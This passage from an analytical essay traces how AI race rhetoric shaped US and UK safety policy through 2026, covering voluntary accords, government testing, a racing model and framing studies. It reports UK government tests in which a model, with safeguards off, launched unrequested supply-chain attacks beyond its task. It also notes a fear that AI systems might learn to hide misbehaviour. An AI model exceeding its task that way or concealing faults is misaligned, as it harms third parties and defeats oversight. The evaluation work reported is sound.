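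The full remark is a short version of the hybrid message, because it treats the lead as a way to manage the risks. Clayton repeated the idea on 16 October, saying "we have to lead and lead responsibly", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He presented leadership and safety as helping each other, as Biden had in his 2024 memorandum, and did not suggest giving up any of the lead. On 30 September he had rejected a pause because other countries would carry on.

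In the same September interview, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compared AI to aviation: "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." Safety rules did help persuade people to fly. But an American airliner cannot carry passengers until the government has certified its design, and the June order disclaimed that kind of advance approval for AI models.

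Some of the year's incidents also strengthened the argument for racing. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by the company's executives. Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people would go to "supplant our leadership", though he did not claim that a foreign state was responsible. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as rivals the country had to stay ahead of.

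### A channel to China

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters, which reported both sides' accounts. The next exchange was due by November. On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, Cybernews reported.

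Those two positions can coexist. One government can use a channel to tell the other that a runaway system is not a deliberate attack. Both have an interest in knowing this, and neither has to trust the other to respect a limit. Governing AI together would mean agreeing on such limits. The AI Action Plan had proposed no talks with China about accidents, so this was a clear change on the fifth safety item. It resumed contacts that Biden's officials had begun in Geneva in 2024, but fell well short of the agreement with authoritarian states that Amodei had called for earlier that month.

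### Congress after the midterms

By the autumn, voters were pressing members of Congress to curb or slow AI, partly because they feared for their jobs. In the November midterms, Democrats won control of the House of Representatives, starting in January 2027. The result created no new duties for developers in 2026. A bill would still have to pass the Senate and be signed by Trump, unless Congress could override his veto.

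Most immediately, the new majority's committee chairs will be able to subpoena information that Democrats could not get before. The Commerce Department had not answered their questions about its work, and the testing framework was still secret. Democrats will also be better placed to bargain over the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill that would combine federal duties on developers with limits on state laws. The bill shares several principles with the accord, including outside evaluation, so the companies would find it awkward to argue that those principles are unworkable.

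Several states had already gone further than Washington. Crowell & Moring pointed to state laws requiring safety plans and incident reports, to safety audits in Illinois, and to new California laws on validating AI auditors. Under the accord, these safeguards are voluntary, but some states were making them compulsory.

### Britain in the same months

The British government responded less dramatically, having kept more of its testing work in public view. On 28 September the UK AISI published results from its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. Testers switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse and gave the model tasks in a simulated network. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its task. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3%, according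 to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Simulations can exaggerate what a model would do in real use, but these tests measured the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack.

Neither the incidents nor such findings led ministers to revive binding AI regulation, the one safety measure that Labour had promised and then postponed. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI, more than two years after Labour's promise. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

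### The six items in December 2026

The categories are the same as in the table for the end of 2024, and the American column covers the federal government only.

| Safety item | United States, December 2026 | United Kingdom, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting possible loss of control | Words only: a study of "model control", and a warning about models acting "in unexpected ways" | Words, backed by published tests |
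| Government testing before release | Voluntary practice: up to 30 days' access under the June order; findings mostly secret | Voluntary practice: findings often public |
| Public money for safety research | Voluntary practice, still small; the June order added no new funds | Voluntary practice: the UK AISI's research and alignment grants |
| Binding duties on developers | Words only: a demand to report incidents, without penalties | Words only: a promise with no bill |
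| International coordination | Voluntary practice: an incident channel with China; joint work on measuring AI | Voluntary practice: coordinates the measurement network |
| Readiness to slow down | Refused, though officials made Anthropic suspend access to one model | Absent |

Since the end of 2024, the United States had lost a legal reporting requirement but gained longer access to models, as well as promises of outside audits. Since the AI Action Plan of July 2025, it had moved towards the safety half on loss of control, testing and talks with China. But it had become more explicit in refusing to slow down, because the leading companies were by then asking for a slowdown.

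### Does self-policing count as a return?

Two Democratic members of the House thought it did not. Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. Their objection concerns what happens when safety conflicts with a company's commercial interests. A company will readily hire an auditor if this costs little and reassures customers. The promise matters most when the auditor finds a serious fault a week before a launch that competitors are trying to beat, but the accord gives the company no legal reason to wait.

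Clayton replied that the government was acting as "the cop on the beat". In a 17 October interview reported by MeriTalk (2026), he rejected the idea that a company could blame an autonomous system for a break-in: "If your product does that, you are responsible." He said the Force was considering mandatory reporting and had to make sure the accord's commitments led to action. He also wanted frank talks in which the government stayed informed but was "not holding people back". He expected the rules to develop from these talks, and had pointed to risk management under the SEC and the Federal Reserve as a model.

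His argument about timing is reasonable. The administration secured promises of audits and board oversight within weeks of the summer's incidents, while Congress passed nothing. Public promises also carry some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman is one of Clayton's deputies. Voluntary standards sometimes become the basis for laws, and the accord allows for this.

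But the bodies Clayton offers as models have compulsory powers. The SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he chaired it, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He also argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. Those laws mostly work after the damage is done, when a victim can identify the company responsible and the company can afford to pay. They are much better suited to an incident like the 20 stray visa applications than to the attack Amodei feared, in which agents take over much of the internet's machinery.

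## Who predicted the drift, and on what grounds?

Before February 2025, many writers predicted that talk of an AI race would lead countries to neglect safety. Far fewer predicted selective uptake, in which a government hears both halves of the hybrid message but acts only on the race half. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, came closest when he warned in January 2023 that people in government would respond to news of a dangerous technology by trying to build it first.

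Only predictions made before Vance's Paris speech count here, because later writers could simply describe what had happened. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) was written after the speech, which it quotes as an example of the claim that racing without safety measures makes a country more secure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) repeats an argument critics made in 2024, that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

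### Early warnings about race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both the race narrative and an actual race could do harm by "incentivising corner-cutting on safety and governance" or by making conflict more likely. The idea was not obscure, since the paper shared the best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics, according to the Cambridge centre's page on it.

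This prediction is broad, because it lists things that might go wrong. The part about governance has held up well, since Trump cited the race as his reason for attacking state AI laws in December 2025. The evidence on safety is mixed. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because less careful rivals might carry on, but government testing of American models grew over the same period.

The investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the British taskforce that became the UK AISI, gave a similar warning in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, arguing that rapid progress in machine learning could create instability between states. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, warned in Foreign Affairs (2019) that countries would rush unsafe AI systems into use simply because they believed they were in a race. He was more specific about the mechanism than Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, because in his account even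 a mistaken belief in a race would be enough. But he also rejected one of the main reasons for the safety half, telling readers that they had no need to fear a robot uprising and that the real threat would come from humans.

In 2023 some writers began to blame warnings about AI, as well as boasts about it, for encouraging a race. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the "spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine" encourages nations to compete for it and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The argument that frightening people about AI can produce both a race and fewer rules comes close to predicting selective uptake. It looked wrong at first, because Biden's order that October created a binding duty to report, but it looked much better after Trump revoked the order.

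Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, wrote in TIME the same year that arms-race talk strengthens the narrative that people need to pursue their own interests. She was thinking mainly of researchers and investors, and believed governments could still agree on a way out.

### A model of racing and safety

These warnings rest on the intuition that competitors take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already turned that intuition into a mathematical model.

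Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.6, the chance of disaster is 0.4.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a number for how bad a rival's victory seems to it. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

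When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can choose its safety level by considering the team in second place. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability Δ and the enmity *e*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning would be about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival. The two are equal when

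*s* = Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it is more careful than that, the second team gains by taking the risk and overtaking it.

| Lead | Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

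In the first two rows, the leader's lead stays the same, but its safety halves because enmity doubles. This matters for the hybrid message, which combines a call for democracies to enlarge their lead with a warning that an authoritarian victory would be terrible. If the message doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1 and lengthens the lead from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%. The lead would have to double to 0.6 to keep that chance at 40%.

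In the calculation, the second team's enmity sets the limit, although Armstrong and colleagues simplified by giving every team the same level of enmity. For an American leader, the limit therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory. Amodei's entente passage, with its "robust military superiority" and its hope for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand, could hardly have reduced that fear.

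Enmity also matters when nobody knows in advance how large the lead will be. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formula puts the average chance of disaster with two teams at 67% when enmity is 1 and 42% when it is 0.5. With five teams, the figures are 83% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust and encouraging teams to merge. Aschenbrenner's plan to bring the American laboratories into one project would merge teams but do little to build trust.

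They also found, to their surprise, that teams behave most safely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut precautions.

The model describes how racers behave but doesn't cover which part of a message a government keeps. It also excludes selective uptake by assumption, because the leader in the model always uses its lead to improve safety, believing that skimping on precautions causes disasters. A government that thinks loss of control is science fiction has no such reason to prioritize safety, and may keep extending its lead however large it already is. The model supports the claim that close and bitter races are dangerous, but predicting the drift also required some knowledge of governments.

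### "We've gotta build it first"

Karnofsky's prediction was about governments. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, he contrasted two ways of thinking about powerful AI. The "caution" frame is about how the world develops AI, with haste as one of the main dangers, while the "competition" frame is about who develops it first. He took both seriously but expected people to overrate the competition frame.

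His reasons were mostly about human psychology and incentives, not China. He argued that people get more excited about helping good guys beat bad guys than about avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone, and that they are too confident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a country's AI industry is lucrative and exciting, while caution rarely is. People also find it easier to imagine falling behind a frightening rival than an AI with goals of its own, which sounds like *The Terminator*.

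Karnofsky described the idea behind the hybrid message three years before its best-known texts appeared. He wrote that someone who favoured caution might still want to move quickly now, so that one country could gain a clear enough lead to "take its time" later.

Karnofsky (2023), in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, explained how a warning could backfire. If you want to persuade a friend that AI could be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous, you start with its power, because otherwise your friend has no reason to care about the danger. But the first point is also easier to understand, so your friend accepts it and sets out to help the right country build AI as fast as possible.

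He was especially worried about this happening in and around governments, above all in national security circles. He thought officials there were obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in global dangers. He summed up their likely reaction as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". He based his warning partly on experience, since he had already seen something like this happen in several important cases, which he declined to name.

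Karnofsky made the most specific prediction before 2025 that people would take up only part of the message. He named the audience, the part it would keep and why. The USCC's call 22 months later for a Manhattan Project for AGI fits his prediction almost exactly, as does Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre. Karnofsky had wanted people to hear that AI could harm those who build it, because that risk gives even the leader a reason to slow down.

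Karnofsky wanted a fuller explanation of why AI systems might deceive people or develop dangerous goals, whereas Nature's editors wanted less talk of all-powerful AI and more about present harms. He also rejected the view that warnings had so far done more harm than good. His prediction was about careless communication, and he still hoped that officials who understood the details would take both halves of the message seriously.

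Governments differed in how far they gave in to the temptation Karnofsky described, so the prediction fits some of them, and some years, better than others. Biden's administration took up parts of both the race half and the safety half of the message within the same year. In Britain, ministers wanted AI mostly for growth and took "safety" out of the UK AISI's name, but the institute went on studying loss of control.

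He also sketched a later sequence in which alarming incidents spread concern about AI, better training makes the incidents rarer, and people conclude that the problem is solved. He feared that the systems might only have learned to hide their misbehaviour. The incidents and the concern came in 2026, but the rest of the sequence is still conjecture.

### The critics of 2024

The hybrid message drew detailed criticism as soon as Aschenbrenner published it. Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner*, from 15 July 2024, is the most relevant to what governments would do. Futerman based his argument on the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears, who asked in his 2023 dissertation why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity. According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the main factor is whether the great powers agree or are rivals.

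Sears studied cases such as atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. In each, some people called for restraint because the threat endangered everyone, while others saw it as a matter of national survival and called for strength. States generally failed to deal with the shared danger when the national survival view prevailed. But they had at least partial success with the ozone hole, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, so rivalry does not make failure certain.

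Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner had treated AI as a national security issue rather than one for humanity as a whole. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the risk AGI poses to humanity, and three to a race with China. He predicted in *Against Aschenbrenner* that treating AI this way would speed up its development, threaten safety measures such as the companies' responsible scaling policies, and make a later slowdown unlikely. He thought a race would begin even without a real competitor, once leaders believed their country's survival depended on supremacy.

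Futerman came closer than most critics to predicting selective uptake, because he explained why the promised slowdown might never come. Anthropic removed the pause from its scaling policy 19 months later, and Trump refused to slow development in September 2026 even when the leading companies asked him to. But Futerman underestimated how much safety work a security agency might be willing to do. CAISI tested more models under its national security mandate than it had under its old name, and the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

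*Questionable Narratives of "Situational Awareness"* predicted a different failure, in which Aschenbrenner's nationalistic tone would make his argument easier to dismiss. But people in Washington accepted the nationalistic part more easily than the rest.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, replied to Amodei's entente strategy on 13 October 2024 in *The Hopium Wars*. He wrote that the West's pursuit of this strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will pursue it too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He called the contest a suicide race because he thought people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so even the side that built it first would lose.

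The United States has not really tested Tegmark's strong prediction, because it sold China advanced chips, which the entente was meant to withhold. Tegmark was more hopeful about governments than his title suggests. He expected countries to adopt binding safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they had for medicines and aircraft, and thought they had not yet done so because the technology was new. Two years later, the US federal government still had none.

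*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which people act as governments and AI companies. Strong safety efforts often failed near the end of the game because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from locking in power. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either. This is evidence of what informed people imagine under pressure, but players, unlike real governments, risk nothing by starting a war.

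### The trap in a large lead

In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman gave the fullest version of the critics' case in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assumed, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this. They argued that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

A country about to lose the race would have reason to attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished. The leader could avoid an attack if the other side didn't understand the stakes, but then the other side wouldn't be racing. The leader could also try to hide its progress, but such a large project would be very hard to conceal. The remaining possibility is a race so close that the other side still hopes to win, in which case the safety buffer "would be completely absent". In the 2013 model a longer lead always allows more caution,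 but Katzke and Futerman object that a long lead may also provoke a war.

They disputed the claim that racing is unavoidable. They thought the contest was a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The numbers are only illustrative, but in a trust dilemma each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so telling a government that its rival will certainly race gives it a reason to race too.

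Katzke and Futerman also admitted that a government could take loss of control seriously and still race. In their example, the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build superintelligence. Karnofsky's story about the friend leaves out this case, in which a government understands the warning and races anyway.

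They wrote that the case for racing to superintelligence was gaining influence in American politics but "has not yet significantly influenced US military and industrial policy". Most American politicians instead wanted a general technological advantage over China. The AI Action Plan of 2025 fits this description, since it defines winning by the size of an AI ecosystem. The predictions about a race to superintelligence therefore concern a policy the US government has not clearly adopted.

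### Did anyone expect governments to take up both halves?

Aschenbrenner predicted a government-led project and wanted it to handle safety as well as speed. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes Aschenbrenner's reason for trusting the government: "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". Checks and balances can restrain a president who abuses a powerful technology, but they don't oblige a president to use a lead in the race for alignment research. As of December 2026, Aschenbrenner's deadline for the project, 2027 or 2028, had not passed, but the administration was still relying on voluntary agreements with individual companies.

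Neither Altman nor Amodei, in their texts of 2024, predicted how officials would treat the advice.

| Prediction | Racing | Selective uptake | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018 | Yes, as a risk | No | Right about governance, mixed on safety |
| Scharre in Foreign Affairs, 2019 | Yes | No | Partly right; missed the danger from AI itself |
| Karnofsky, January 2023 | Yes | Yes, and named governments | Largely right about the US after 2024, less so about Britain |
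| Nature's editorial, 2023 | Yes | In part | Wrong about 2023, then right about US regulation |
| *Against Aschenbrenner*, July 2024 | Yes | Nearly | Right about slowing down, too pessimistic about testing |
| *The Hopium Wars*, October 2024 | Yes, on both sides | No; expected national standards | Racing claim untested; no binding US standards |
| Katzke and Futerman, December 2024 | Yes, if states seek superintelligence | No | Untested |

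A race was not very difficult to predict, since the United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022 and politicians in both countries had said they wanted to lead. None of these writers said how likely their warnings were to come true, so it is hard to say how surprised they would have been if a government had done better than they warned. Correct predictions are also easier to find in hindsight, because people keep quoting the warnings that came true.

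Karnofsky's prediction deserves more credit because he made it when it could easily have proved wrong, and in 2023 it seemed to be failing. But neither he nor the critics of 2024 foresaw that a government would keep testing models while avoiding the word "safety", or that one would talk of winning while selling chips to its rival. They also did not foresee that leading AI companies would ask for a slower race and a president would turn them down.

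## Did the message itself cause the drift?

The hybrid message was probably a minor cause of the drift. Trump repeatedly gave the race with China as a reason to reject or weaken safety measures, but American technology companies had been using that argument since at least 2018. Trump had also promised to revoke Biden's AI order before any of the three texts of 2024 came out. Britain and the European Union postponed or loosened rules mainly to promote growth, and talked much less about a lead over China.

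### How the message could have caused it

The argument that the message caused the drift begins with what political scientists call securitisation. Leaders present an issue as a matter of national survival, which lets them take measures that people would otherwise resist. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and concluded that securitisation largely drives talk of an AI cold war. A message that calls AI both dangerous and decisive gives officials strong reason to see it as a security threat.

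The race half brings immediate rewards. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI had pushed for more spending by pointing to China, and both won large contracts. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. The arms-race story also gives American AI companies their government's backing, as the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* points out.

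The safety half has weaker supporters, and nothing in the message obliges a government that accepts the race half to accept the safety half too. Politicians can even use the race half to argue against the safety half. When Senator Ted Cruz announced his 2025 hearing on winning the AI race, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes this remark as typical.

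The clearest example came on 21 May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an AI order a few hours before the ceremony. The draft would have set up a voluntary review in which developers gave the government their strongest models between 14 and 90 days before release, according to press accounts collected in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). The hybrid message implies that a country in the lead has time to wait 90 days. Trump drew the opposite conclusion, and the version he signed twelve days later reduced the maximum review period to 30 days.

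Trump's stated reason may not have been his real one. His administration had competing factions, and Republicans were divided over whether to side with the industry or with worried voters, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Still, he chose to cite the AI race, and the order did get weaker.

So the race argument probably did some damage to safety policy. Whether officials got it from people who also wanted safety is a separate question.

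### Had officials read it?

Most of the race half of the message was circulating long before 2024, without any promise to slow down later. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition could leave the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI.

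The best evidence of influence concerns Biden's officials. Transformer, drawing on a report in WIRED, links the 2022 chip controls to a few people, including Jason Matheny, who had worked on existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT's release, parts of the administration took up the idea that AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner a lasting advantage. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China". These officials had absorbed much of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei were saying and moved in the same circles. But they also wrote the reporting duty and the testing plans, so the government with the closest ties to the hybrid message was the one that acted on both halves of it.

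There is less evidence of the texts' influence under Trump. His AI Action Plan cites none of the three. His daughter Ivanka recommended Aschenbrenner's essays online in September 2024, but she held no office. Jacob Helberg, who sat on the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, later became a senior State Department official. He may have brought the idea into government, but this doesn't prove that he got it from Aschenbrenner.

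Some of Trump's advisers rejected the premise of the message. According to Transformer, Sriram Krishnan thought events had already disproved the idea that AGI was near, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Neither view comes from Aschenbrenner, who thought the race mattered because AGI was near. Both are much closer to what Andreessen had been writing since 2023. These officials would have had a complete argument for racing even if they had never heard the hybrid message.

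Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, has since gone further. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies, and that many of the people who spread the story profit from it. By contrast, the historian Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports his view that rivalry with China largely explains why Washington has not regulated the companies.

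If Ferguson is right, only an agreement with China would free the US government to regulate. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the government could have regulated all along, and people who repeated the race story share the blame for its failure to do so. In the summer of 2026, the government arranged early access to models without any deal with China, which partly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. But it did not adopt binding rules, which are the subject of Ferguson's claim.

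### What experiments have found about race framing

Framing research studies how presentation changes people's opinions when the facts stay the same. An ideal test of the hybrid message would give randomly chosen officials the race half, the safety half, both or neither, and then measure their support for testing or slowing down. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but several experiments come close.

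Researchers at GovAI, a group then based at Oxford, ran the closest experiment in 2018. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all 2,000 American respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. One group of about 500 read nothing more. A second group read an article urging the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two groups read that a race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one with a quotation from Elon Musk and the other with a quotation from Stephen Hawking. All respondents then rated two statements. One supported more military AI even if that risked a worse race. The other supported cooperation with China, which could include common safety standards, even if the United States gave up some advantages.

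The nationalist article had no detectable effect on either answer. Only the article with Musk's warning had one, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking version carried a similar warning about war but had no detectable effect, which is a reason to be careful with the Musk result. Three articles and two questions make six comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

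The nationalist result is also limited because even the comparison group had read that a race was under way. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding an argument for racing, not the effect of mentioning the race. Respondents mostly did not see the two policies as alternatives. Their answers about the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), which suggests that ordinary people can hold something like both halves of the message at once.

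Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested politicians instead. In late 2021, they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email told a story, gave expert information, or only introduced the think tank, and each stressed either technological competition or ethical problems. Compared with the plain introduction, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. One story was about growing competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

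In Schiff and Schiff's study, state legislators engaged as much with ethics as with competition. This is evidence against the claim that politicians find the race half of the message irresistible. But the study measured clicks on links and sign-ups for a webinar, and a legislator may click on a story about a wrongful arrest and then vote for data centres. State legislators also aren't responsible for defence or foreign policy, so they may care less about China than officials in Washington do.

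Two other experiments show that framing can shift people's views on protections. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu found that Chinese internet users became more willing to share personal data after a reminder of the technology conflict with the United States. What appears to be the study's registered plan, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, called for 2,400 participants in groups of about 250 to 300. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that a positive account of AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulating AI. The Chinese result is the most direct sign that rivalry makes people give up safeguards, although sharing your own data differs from letting a company skip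 a safety test.

Polls also make it unlikely that the message worked by turning voters against safety. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution, gave American voters an option much like the hybrid message. Half wanted the country to use its advantage to stop anyone building very powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while only 23% wanted to race ahead of China, TIME reported. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that in March 2025, 62% of voters wanted strict rules even if these slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules. Its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a year later most still wanted stricter rules, even when the pollster warned that China might take the lead.

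Campaign groups choose the wording of their polls, but a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a prominent advocate of out-competing China, found an even bigger majority for safety. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of adults wanted to keep safety and data rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Americans also want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes public opinion as broadly in line with the White House's talk of a race. The public still supported both halves of the message, so if the message caused the drift, it did so through officials and the people around them.

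### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is the 2024 election. Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, six months before Aschenbrenner published his essays, so the decision can't have come from a misreading of them. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform and said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development.

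Those promises also show how "safety" had become tied to an older quarrel over content moderation, the removal of false or hateful posts by social media companies. In Iowa, Trump promised at the same time to stop people using AI to censor Americans. To many Republicans, an official who asked for "safe" AI sounded like one who wanted chatbots to refuse conservative opinions. Unlike the race argument, this association explains why Lutnick complained of censorship when he renamed the US institute, and why the Action Plan's only condition on companies that sold language models to the government concerned ideological bias. It also explains how officials who dislike the word "safety" because of censorship can keep testing models for biological weapons risks under another name.

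DeepSeek's R1 model came too late to cause the first American step, Trump's revocation of Biden's order. The Chinese company released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of the revocation, and investors panicked a week later, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Sacks then said that R1 had proved Trump right, because Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". R1 did make the American lead look smaller, which by the logic of the hybrid message left less room for caution, and it may well have made Vance's audience in Paris more receptive. But Trump loosened chip controls within a year, when a government frightened by DeepSeek should have tightened them.

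Industry pressure explains the chip sales better, at least if it means pressure from Nvidia and from investors with friends in the White House. It does not explain why Trump refused when OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a slower pace. The table adds Britain's own motives and compares all five explanations with the message.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Fit with events |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 election | A sudden American change in January 2025 and little elsewhere | Good for Biden's order; cannot explain the November 2024 call for an AGI project, or Britain |
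| "Safety" tied to content moderation | Officials drop the word and the work on bias, but keep weapons tests | Good for the American institute; does not explain the refusal to slow down |
| DeepSeek | More racing and tighter chip controls from early 2025 | Poor, except perhaps for tone |
| Industry pressure | Policy follows the companies' wishes | Good for chip sales; poor for autumn 2026 |
| Britain's search for growth and good relations with Washington | No law for frontier developers and friendlier language, while technical work continues | Good for Britain |
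| The hybrid message | Both halves reach officials, who act on the first and postpone the second | Partial for the US after 2024; poor elsewhere |

These causes can also work together. A party that already disliked "safety" would be more likely to notice the half of the message about beating China.

### Four governments compared

#### The United States

The three texts and most of the people making the argument stayed the same between December 2024 and February 2025. The government changed, and policy changed within hours of the inauguration. The message therefore cannot by itself explain the sudden change in policy. It could still have contributed, since the same advice may affect officials who fear loss of control differently from those who don't. That would make the message risky to give to some governments, which is a narrower criticism than saying it causes drift.

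The partial return of safety measures in 2026 is a second test, because this time the president stayed the same. Anthropic's Mythos seems to have "spooked officials into opening a dialogue" with China, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Officials were reacting to what a model could do, which they had not come to fear from reading any essay.

The partisan split may also have hardened over time. Early American policymaking on AI looked bipartisan, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states. If the parties had not yet settled their positions in 2024, a different Republican candidate might have kept more of Biden's order.

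#### Britain

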